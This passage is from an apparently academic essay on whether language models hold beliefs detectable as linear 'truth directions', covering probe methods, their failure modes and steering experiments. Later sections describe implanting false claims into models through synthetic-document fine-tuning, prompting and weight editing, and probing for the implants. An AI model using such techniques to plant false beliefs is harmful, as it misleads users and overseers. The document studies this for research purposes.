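A probe trained on the consistency loss alone could output 0.5 for everything, and one trained on the confidence loss alone could output 0 for everything. The last two rows show a side effect noted by Levinstein and Herrmann. A probe always reduces its loss by moving its scores from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0, however unsure the model is, so the scores can at best show which answer the model believes, not how strongly it believes it.

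Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also placed questions with wrong answers before the real ones. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few features other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

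### Why almost any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this argument fails. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can have the scores p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, whatever h is.

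For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" each have 14 letters, so the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 for both. "Is snow white?" has 11, so the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0. Two of the three answers are wrong, but the loss is zero because it depends only on whether the two texts in a pair receive opposite scores, not on why the scores differ.

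In a second proof, Farquhar and colleagues correct a slight bias in the loss and extend the result to scores between 0 and 1. Reversing a working probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged.

These proofs show that bad probes with a low loss exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent every such feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they took prompts about whether a movie review was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Such a probe favoured "positive" for prompts ending in one of the words and "negative" for those ending in the other.

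A more natural version replaced the random word with a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the reviews' actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

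In another experiment, the probes had to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt, Alice answered several examples correctly but always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt included no opinion on the final text. Nearly half of the probes from Contrast-Consistent Search gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts but did relatively well on other topics. These probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other methods that don't use labels were less affected and remained accurate on companies.

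Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that these probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Where the prompt stated an opinion, a probe could have detected whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the earlier one. The prompt also made Alice's answer the likelier continuation, so the probe may have tracked how likely the output was. The company experiment is harder to explain by matching words. But whichever feature the probes found, it wasn't the review's sentiment or the text's topic, and the loss did not show this.

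Coherence may contribute little to the success of Contrast-Consistent Search. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Levinstein and Herrmann found an even simpler failure when they applied the method to plain statements and their negations. Its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, although the loss was very low. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation before training should have prevented this but did not.

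### How far stricter coherence would help

Contrast-Consistent Search checks only one rule, which relates a claim to its negation. A fuller set of rules would exclude more directions that track something other than belief, such as "believed by most people". If three people vote on two claims, each claim can have two supporters while only one person accepts both, so a majority accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction. A direction for majority opinion would therefore break the rules for "and" on claims that divide people, though not on settled facts, where nearly everyone agrees.

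Tests of logical coherence cannot exclude every direction that tracks something other than truth, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true at world *w*", where *w* is some imagined state of affairs. In a consistent detective story, for instance, every claim and its negation have opposite truth values, and a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. A direction that tracked the opinions of a consistent but mistaken person would pass too.

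Some directions extend to combinations of sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applied probes trained on simple factual statements to sentences that joined two of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes worked for both "and" and "or", but considerably better for "and" on three topics. This is encouraging for the part of coherence that concerns logical combinations, and well beyond what Azaria and Mitchell's probes could do.

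The evidence on rewording is less favourable. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They tested ten models and trained new probes on the changed statements, so a poor score could not be due to a probe having been trained on a different kind of sentence. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes of Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by how low a probability the model assigned them. The models' own judgements of "true" or "false" also got worse, somewhat faster than the probes did.

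Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. But a model, like a person, may fail to understand a sentence full of typos and still hold the belief that the original sentence expressed, which could explain part of the result. The experiment also omits the most direct test of coherence, which is whether one fixed direction gives a statement and its translation the same score. It used a separate probe for each set of changed statements, so it shows only whether true and false statements remain separable.

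### Uniformity across layers, instructions and tasks

A researcher who wants to know what a model believes about a disputed question has no labels for it, so they must rely on a direction built from other subjects. This is the main reason to require uniformity, meaning that the direction works the same way in every subject. If the true and false sides swap when the subject changes, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading the activations. They allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal and in some sense have beliefs, but it would not have a single belief-like representation. Uniformity is not enough by itself, because a direction that recorded a cheerful tone or familiar phrasing could work equally well in every subject.

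In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for truth directions at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

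Poulis and colleagues explain this by separating the difference between true and false statements into two parts. One part reverses when a sentence contains "not", and the other stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing part accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable part for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the stable part dominated in later layers. A researcher's verdict on uniformity could therefore depend on which layer they chose. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last few layers of a larger model, with a different kind of probe and more varied statements.

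When Poulis and colleagues added an instruction, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. Differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions. With the instruction, probes trained on arithmetic also worked better on facts about cities.

Perpendicular directions need not sort statements differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Suppose activations have two numbers, with a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, where 1 means that they point the same way and −1 that they are opposite.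 But differences in the second number are so small that they hardly affect any score. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives

(100 × 1 − 0.01 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 0.01 × 9) ≈ 0.998

so the two directions would rank statements almost identically. In Ying and colleagues' data, this weighted similarity predicted almost perfectly how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another (R² = 0.98), while ordinary similarity was a much poorer guide (R² = 0.56). How well a direction transfers is therefore better evidence about uniformity than its angle.

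Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Directions for sums with one operation also worked badly on sums with two or three. But Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' own answers, and a model that hasn't counted the cities may have no belief about the total. The low scores on hard tasks are therefore a weaker objection to a belief direction than the reversal on simple negated facts.

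### How much variation would refute a single direction

When a probe for one subject fails on another, a direction that works for both may still exist. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction, in Llama-3.3-70B. Most transferred well between these kinds, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist.

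A probe can succeed on pooled data without finding a general truth direction. Suppose a model stores the truth of statements about cities in the first of two numbers, and the truth of sums in the second. True statements about cities have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), while true sums have (0, 1) and false sums (0, −1). A probe trained on cities uses the direction (1, 0) and gives every sum a score of 0. A probe trained on both finds (1, 1), which gives every true item a score of 1 and every false item −1. This direction is the two unrelated directions added together, so it would not work for a third subject stored elsewhere. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be combinations of specialised ones.

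The decisive test therefore leaves one subject out of training. A researcher would fix one layer, one direction and one form of prompt, train a probe on many other subjects, and test it on the one left out. A second probe, trained on that subject, would show how much signal a probe can find there. For the lists of five cities, the signal above chance was 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and the probe for shorter lists recovered 0.07 of it, or 22%. For sycophantic lies, probes trained on other kinds of truth recovered about 0.05 of at least 0.45, or at most about 11%.

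A sensible rule would reject a single direction if it recovered less than half of the available signal on several subjects where the model's behaviour shows that it has a view. A score clearly below 0.5 should count more heavily against the direction, because it would then be reversed for that subject. The threshold of half the signal is a convention, but a researcher can commit to it in advance. By this rule, the claim that one kind of probe works at every layer is already false. The more modest claim that one direction in the later layers works for many simple statements is still open. Both low figures came from probes trained on narrow data, and Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks.

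### Probes that follow the model's preferred answer

A direction could work for every subject because it records which answer the model prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that probes for correctness largely find this preference. They define an answer basin as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability. If a model can reach the answer 12 by three routes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass of 12 is 0.6. In multiple-choice tests, they used the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

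Correct answers usually have more probability mass than wrong ones, so Yu and colleagues separated correctness from mass. They trained some probes on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer, and others on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. Both groups learned to score correct answers higher. If activations contained a prominent signal for correctness itself, both groups should have found it. But on new questions, only the first group chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log probability per token. The second group chose it less often than the baseline. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three tests.

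In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only to rank pairs of wrong answers by mass, then applied them to new science exam questions. The probes' top choice was correct on 69.7% to 83.3% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 50.0% to 65.4% for the baseline. A probe can therefore do well on a test of accuracy without being trained on any true answers, provided that the model tends to give true answers more mass.

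These results are partly encouraging for the search for a belief direction, because a direction for mass matches the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. But mass is a kind of output probability, close to the share of assent that Hofweber and colleagues use to define a model's degree of belief. The results therefore can't distinguish a belief direction from a direction for output likelihood. They also don't rule out a weaker signal for truth alongside the one for mass. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

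### Which notion of truth training would produce

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, which learned to separate true from false statements because each kind tends to occur with its own, gives a more detailed idea of what a truth direction might record. Each training text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that infers the kind of text from the first one saves, on average, this many bits in predicting the second:

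H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a text is true provides an average of 1 bit of information when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the toy model learned to distinguish true texts from false ones. It memorised the facts after about 1,000 batches of training data, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

The memorised facts are part of the mechanism. The subject brings up the attribute the model remembers, and attention combines this with the attribute given in the text. The two partly cancel if they match, which leaves a smaller activation than a mismatch does. A later step rescales all activations to the same length, which turns the difference in size into a difference that a linear probe can detect and makes the model's next prediction more confident after a match.

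In this model, a statement counts as "true" if it agrees with the most common claim about its subject in the training data. If most of the texts gave the wrong country for a city, the model would memorise that country, and the correct statement would produce the mismatch. The false statement would then fall on the true side of the direction. This result would fit either a belief direction or a direction for "widely asserted".

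Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same conditions outside the toy model. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the event mentions with a definite label were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, though still in less than one in a thousand pairs. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times as probable when the statement followed true sentences as when it followed false ones. Both findings fit their explanation, but neither shows that large models form truth directions in this way.

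The explanation also does not guarantee uniformity. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their models on one kind of fact at a time. If the mechanism carries over, we might expect a shared direction only for falsehoods that tend to appear together in text. A page with one error about capital cities may well contain another, but there is less reason to expect errors in arithmetic on it.

### People are incoherent too

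A defender of belief directions can reply that people would also fail many of these tests. People contradict themselves and change their answers when a question is reworded, and we still say that they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that people are only coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and they ask no more of models. But unless there is a limit on how much incoherence is acceptable, a defender could use this reply to excuse any result.

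The model's own behaviour provides one limit on how consistent a direction should be. Suppose a direction puts two wordings of the same claim on opposite sides 30% of the time. If the model's answers and decisions change just as often, and on the same claims, the direction may be accurately recording an inconsistent model. But if the model's behaviour changes only 5% of the time, most of the inconsistency comes from the direction, and comparing it with human inconsistency is irrelevant.

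*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes an inconsistent model as a mixture of views, each with a probability. If a model has a 70% chance of answering from a view in which a bridge is safe and a 30% chance of answering from one in which it isn't, its answers will contradict each other. But its degrees of belief, 0.7 and 0.3, are coherent, as are those of any fixed mixture of coherent views. A mixture can therefore explain contradictory answers, but it can't explain a probe that gives 0.9 to both "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe", unless the wording itself changes the mixture.

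The other limit comes from directions known to track something other than belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's negation detector gave plain and negated statements average scores of 0.968 and 0.035, which add up to 1.003. Even a strict pass mark for that sum would not have caught it, but its accuracy of about 55% did. A researcher should therefore test one frozen direction on all three standards and compare it with directions built to record negation, familiarity and output likelihood. Suppose the model's answers conflict on 5% of reworded claims and the best of these comparison directions conflicts on 30%. A candidate that conflicts on 28% is barely better than that comparison direction, while one that conflicts on 8% is nearly as consistent as the model.

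## Whether the model uses the direction

A direction could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still have no effect on what the model writes. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a successful probe shows that activations carry information about some feature of the world, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about the temperature, whether or not anyone is looking. A thermometer can also control a heating system, which comes on when the reading drops. Use, the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, requires a model to rely on a representation in much the way that the heating relies on this thermometer.

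Harding drew a similar distinction in 2023 for linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

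Researchers can easily test whether a model uses a direction that represents grammatical number. After "People", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the activation for "People" along this direction from plural to singular, and "is" becomes more likely than "are", the model was using the direction. Use of a belief direction is harder to test because a belief doesn't require any particular word to come next.

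Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion for a different reason. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but the paper argues that the two explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need the criterion. The criterion is still worth keeping in the search for a belief direction, because a direction that stayed correct through all the model's mistakes couldn't explain any of them.

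*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes the results less general. This matters for belief because a person can use the same belief to answer a question, plan a trip and catch someone in a lie. A direction that the model uses only to answer true-or-false questions meets the use criterion for that task but is still far from being a belief.

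### The umbrella and the newspaper

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imaginary experiment. It is raining, you don't want to get wet, and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep you dry. The activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" lies far out on the true side. A researcher pushes it to the false side and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some temporary protection, that is evidence that the model uses the direction.

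The new advice is worse, but it still makes sense. Someone who had lost only that belief would also choose the newspaper. If the model had recommended the apple or written gibberish, the push would probably have damaged much more than a belief about umbrellas.

In this experiment, the prompt doesn't contain the sentence about umbrellas, so that sentence has no activation to push. The researcher could add it, but the model learned during training what umbrellas are for and can recall this at the word "umbrella". The push might then change nothing, even if the direction were how the model records what it believes. A better test would use a fact that the model can get only from the prompt, for instance that, of three canisters, the blue one contains an umbrella.

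How a model acts on a belief also depends on its goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whose goal is to deceive as much as one whose goal is to tell the truth, although the two will behave very differently. They see this as a difficulty because nobody has a good overall account of how a language model decides what to write. But a researcher can make use of it by setting the goal in the prompt. In the invented results below, the model picks one of the three canisters before and after a researcher pushes "the blue canister has an umbrella inside" towards false.

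| Goal in the prompt | Picks blue before the push | Picks blue after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Stay dry | 90% | 20% |
| Get soaked for a film scene | 5% | 40% |

The same push makes the model choose the blue canister less often under one goal and more often under the other, as a change of belief should. A push that made the model avoid the blue canister, or made it more negative in general, would make it choose blue less often under both goals.

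### Turning FALSE into TRUE

The best-known early interventions are much simpler. Marks and Tegmark first looked for where LLaMA-2-13B might store a statement's truth. They gave it two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how much more likely "TRUE" was than "FALSE" after each copy.

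Three groups of activations mattered. One was at the name of the city, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model had practically settled on its answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark chose this group for their pushes. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as far as the probe could tell, and measured

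effect = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If D is −0.6 for false statements before the push, 0.5 for them after it, and 0.8 for true statements, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. The table gives the effect on false statements about Spanish words. The other method in the table, logistic regression, is a standard way to train a linear probe.

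| Direction built from | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether pushing along its direction will have an effect. The two probes built from the cities data classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model one direction had six times the effect of the other. Building a probe from both the "larger" and "smaller" data, instead of "larger" alone, made it more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut its effect by more than half.

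The control for likely text, in the last row, makes it harder to interpret these results as changes of belief. In the larger model, too, it had about as much effect on false statements as the truth directions did. It was less effective at making the model treat true statements as false, scoring 0.27 while the truth directions scored 0.89 or more. Marks and Tegmark list why the control succeeded among the questions they could not answer.

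### Why equally accurate probes push differently

An example adapted from Marks and Tegmark's explanation shows how two perfect probes can have different effects. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first starts at 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second starts at 0. Formal wording adds 0.5 to both numbers, and informal wording subtracts 0.5 from both. A formal true statement then has the activation (1.5, 0.5), and an informal true one has (0.5, −0.5).

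The difference of means is (2, 0). Logistic regression finds the direction that most cleanly separates true from false statements, so it subtracts the second number from the first to cancel out formality, which gives (1, −1). Both probes classify every statement correctly. Adding either direction to the average false statement raises its score on that direction's probe to the average score of the true statements.

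| False statement | Activation | After adding (2, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Informal | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

If the model's later layers use the sign of the first number, adding (2, 0) turns each false statement into the true statement of the same style. Adding (1, −1) works for the false formal statement but also makes it informal. It fails for the false informal statement because the first number is still negative.

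It also produces the activation (−0.5, −1.5), which no sentence in the example has. The later layers were never trained on such an input, so their response may tell us little about how the model normally works. Real activations have thousands of numbers that vary together, so a push along one line can easily produce an activation that no text would, especially if the push is strong. Both a null result and a dramatic one are then hard to interpret, and a researcher should at least check that pushed activations stay within the range of ordinary ones.

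### From a label to a decision

A push that changes only the answer to "true or false?" is limited evidence that the model uses the direction, even if the push is perfectly natural. The prompt already makes a one-word label likely, and the model may have started to prepare that label by the end of the statement. In that case, the push changes only the prepared label. Marks and Tegmark partly address this objection, since true and false statements also separated when they plotted activations without any labelled examples in the prompt. But they applied every push in a prompt that asked for a label. A change in the model's plan would be stronger evidence, because the claim would have to combine with a goal and other facts, and the push could not produce that change by favouring a single word.

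*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to this, because the models it studies reason in writing before they decide. The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input. A belief in this sense is whatever guides the response, whether or not the model holds it true. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the representations of Paris and New York are competing beliefs, and the final answer is the action.

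To find out which belief is dominant, researchers copy an activation from the reasoning into a separate run of the model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts towards Paris. A belief's dominance is the share of activations, taken from many layers and positions, that count towards it. If 60 activations in 100 produce Paris and 20 produce New York, their dominance is 0.60 and 0.20, so Paris leads by 0.40.

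In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the true answer had a median lead of 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question. A neutral mention of the rival answer, such as "New York is a city", reduced the lead to 0.34, and asserting that New York was the capital reduced it to −0.35. In Llama-3.3-70B, the three figures were 0.61, 0.49 and 0.21. The measure therefore depends on more than whether the prompt mentions the rival answer.

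For the intervention, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues searched the model's own reasoning for an activation that encoded the losing answer, at a position where no layer encoded the winning one. They mixed it into later positions and restored the original length each time:

h_new = (h + αb) × |h| / |h + αb|

where h is the activation at a later position, b is the borrowed one and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and αb is (3, 0), the sum is (6, 4), with a length of about 7.2. Shrinking it back to 5 gives roughly (4.2, 2.8). Because the borrowed activation comes from the model itself and the length stays normal, the result is less likely to be wildly unnatural, although the mixture could still be one that no text produces.

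Across the two models and two tasks, the intervention moved the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance is 50%. Any movement counted as a success, however small, so these rates don't measure how often the final answer changed. The final answer sometimes changed even when the researchers kept the written reasoning the same. Using noise or unrelated representations instead had no comparable effect.

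This is decent evidence that the representations guide decisions. It is weaker evidence about belief in the ordinary sense, because the model was given a representation of New York and then produced the name "New York". Making a concept prominent can make its name more likely without making any claim about it more credible to the model. Asking the model where to post a letter to the French president would be a harder test.

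One of their other experiments does use a different kind of output, one that doesn't mention the city. They showed the models labelled examples and asked them to predict how dominant a belief was in their own activations, as low, middle or high, without explaining what the labels measured. Injecting the false answer into Gemma raised the share of "high" predictions for that answer from 17% to 47%.

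### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of their own choosing, in four grades of plausibility, and looked for them in everything the model did, rather than starting from a direction and looking for its effects. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data end.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
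| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | A rising against Assad in December 2024 failed |

Each claim came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of getting Llama-3.3-70B to accept the claim. First, they used prompting. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and they kept the one that worked best. Second, they split the description into single sentences and directly edited Llama's weights so that each sentence's subject led to its new object. Third, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

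Direct editing did badly almost everywhere. Prompting and training on documents both produced models that acted on most of the false claims, except some egregious ones. In one task the model had to improve a trading algorithm, and the false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. Both the prompted model and the document-trained model built those ratios into their code. The documents were all in English, but the models trained on them also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

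The two methods gave different results when somebody challenged the model. In one test, the instructions told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still said the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said voters had defeated it. Document-trained models also held most of their claims through four rounds of argument with another model, though they sometimes gave up the egregious ones. Even when it reasoned at length, a document-trained Qwen3-32B switched sides in at most about 10% of cases.

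Slocum and colleagues then applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, to the activations. They counted a claim as implanted if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Both prompted and document-trained claims met this criterion at high rates, again except for the most egregious ones. The probe thus classified prompted claims as true even though a few sceptical lines were enough to make the model abandon many of them.

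The probe's readings at least roughly tracked the model's behaviour in both contexts, so the passing scores do not show that it misread the model. Those scores came from a context with the persuasive instructions and no challenge, where the model did act on the claims. When Slocum and colleagues took the readings again with the sceptical instructions in place, scores for prompted claims fell further than scores for document-trained ones. The first readings could not show how easily the model would abandon a claim. One reading is therefore not enough to credit a model with an implanted belief. The probe should still classify the claim as true under the same challenges used to test the model's answers.

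Pretending produces a similar pattern. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on simple questions but poorly once it also had to scrutinise its reasoning. When a model was trained on synthetic documents, a warning at the top of each one that its contents were false made little difference to what the model learned, except for egregious claims. But when a model was trained on chats in which it was told to pretend, the claim disappeared from its answers once those instructions were removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that such training changes how the model plays a role, but not how it usually answers.

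### Differences that need not be disbelief

Passing the ordinary probe shows only that implanted claims resemble true statements along one direction. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained stricter probes to find any direction that distinguishes implanted false claims from true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. A probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents, because the implanted true facts did too.

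These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. For document-trained claims, they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true facts, the probes could also use traces of synthetic training, and they detected more of the earlier events. All the later events and some of the earlier ones remained indistinguishable from ordinary knowledge.

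Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference that a probe detects may not be disbelief. They broke one of the strict probe directions into simpler features. Some respond to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been separating surprising claims from unsurprising ones, and people often believe claims that surprised them at first.

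If a strict probe cannot pick out a claim, we can't safely conclude that the model believes it, either. The model may merely lack information that contradicts the claim, and many of the claims about later events were already plausible to the untrained model. A linear probe also can't detect differences that no single direction captures.

Smith and colleagues praise the study as a way to examine whether a model has a belief, but they add that checking whether an implant worked takes essentially the same techniques as checking any other belief. Although researchers know the content and origin of an implanted fact, they still need a definition of belief to decide whether the model believes it.

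None of these tests moves an activation along the truth direction either. They show that the model uses the implanted fact and that a probe can read it, but the model could be using the fact without using that direction. The missing experiment would take the model that sets a smart oven to 450°F for cakes, shift its activations towards false along the truth direction wherever it processes the claim, and check whether the code goes back to 350°F.

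### Beliefs that the training data never state

Slocum and colleagues' documents repeat each claim many times. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, instead trained models on text that almost never states the belief. They started from Beck's theory in psychotherapy that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people feel, notice and attempt. They used GPT-4o to generate about 343 short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. They did the same for the beliefs of being worthless and unlovable, and for the opposites of all three. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

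They then gave ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. They analysed only the kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the person copes or explains what happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often. The training did more than make the models' choices gloomier or more cheerful in general. Among the chosen replies that shared the trained belief's tone, about half expressed that belief, compared with the third expected from an even split.

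Wu and colleagues tested models trained on "incapable" reactions against models trained on "capable" ones with factual questions, a kind that never appeared in the training data. They used only questions that both answered correctly when they had to answer. Given the option, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They were also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong. The pair of beliefs about being lovable, however, had no clear effect on behaviour, and on one measure the models changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

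Wu and colleagues also estimated a direction for the belief from activations on 12 questionnaire items of the kind covered in training, then added it to a model without that training. At the best settings, this produced 30% to 60% of the shift that training had produced on the other kinds of question. They also removed the part of the weight changes specific to one belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of choices with the trained belief's tone from 51.1% to 44.8%, compared with 49.9% when they removed the part for a different belief. An even split would be 33.3%, so removal eliminated about a third of the excess over that level.

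Wu and colleagues study a direction for a view of oneself, not for truth, but work on truth directions could borrow their design, which estimates a direction in one setting and tests it in others by adding and removing it. The evidence that the model uses the direction is still incomplete, because the tests of the direction used the questionnaire, while the results on factual questions come from fully trained models. The questionnaire also has a weakness. It counted the reply with the highest average log probability per token as the model's "choice". When Wu and colleagues subtracted how likely each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the shift may therefore come from the model giving certain kinds of reply a higher probability whatever the situation. The extra "I don't know" answers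 are harder to explain this way, though a model that has learned to write hesitantly might pick that option partly for its wording. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory says a belief should.

### When a probe can read what the model ignores

Pushing a model along a direction can show that the direction affects the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the direction tests that reliance more directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found in a model and measured how much worse it did at its task. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor predictor of how much the model's performance depended on it.

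The usual way to remove a direction is to subtract the activation's position along it:

h_new = h − (h · w) w

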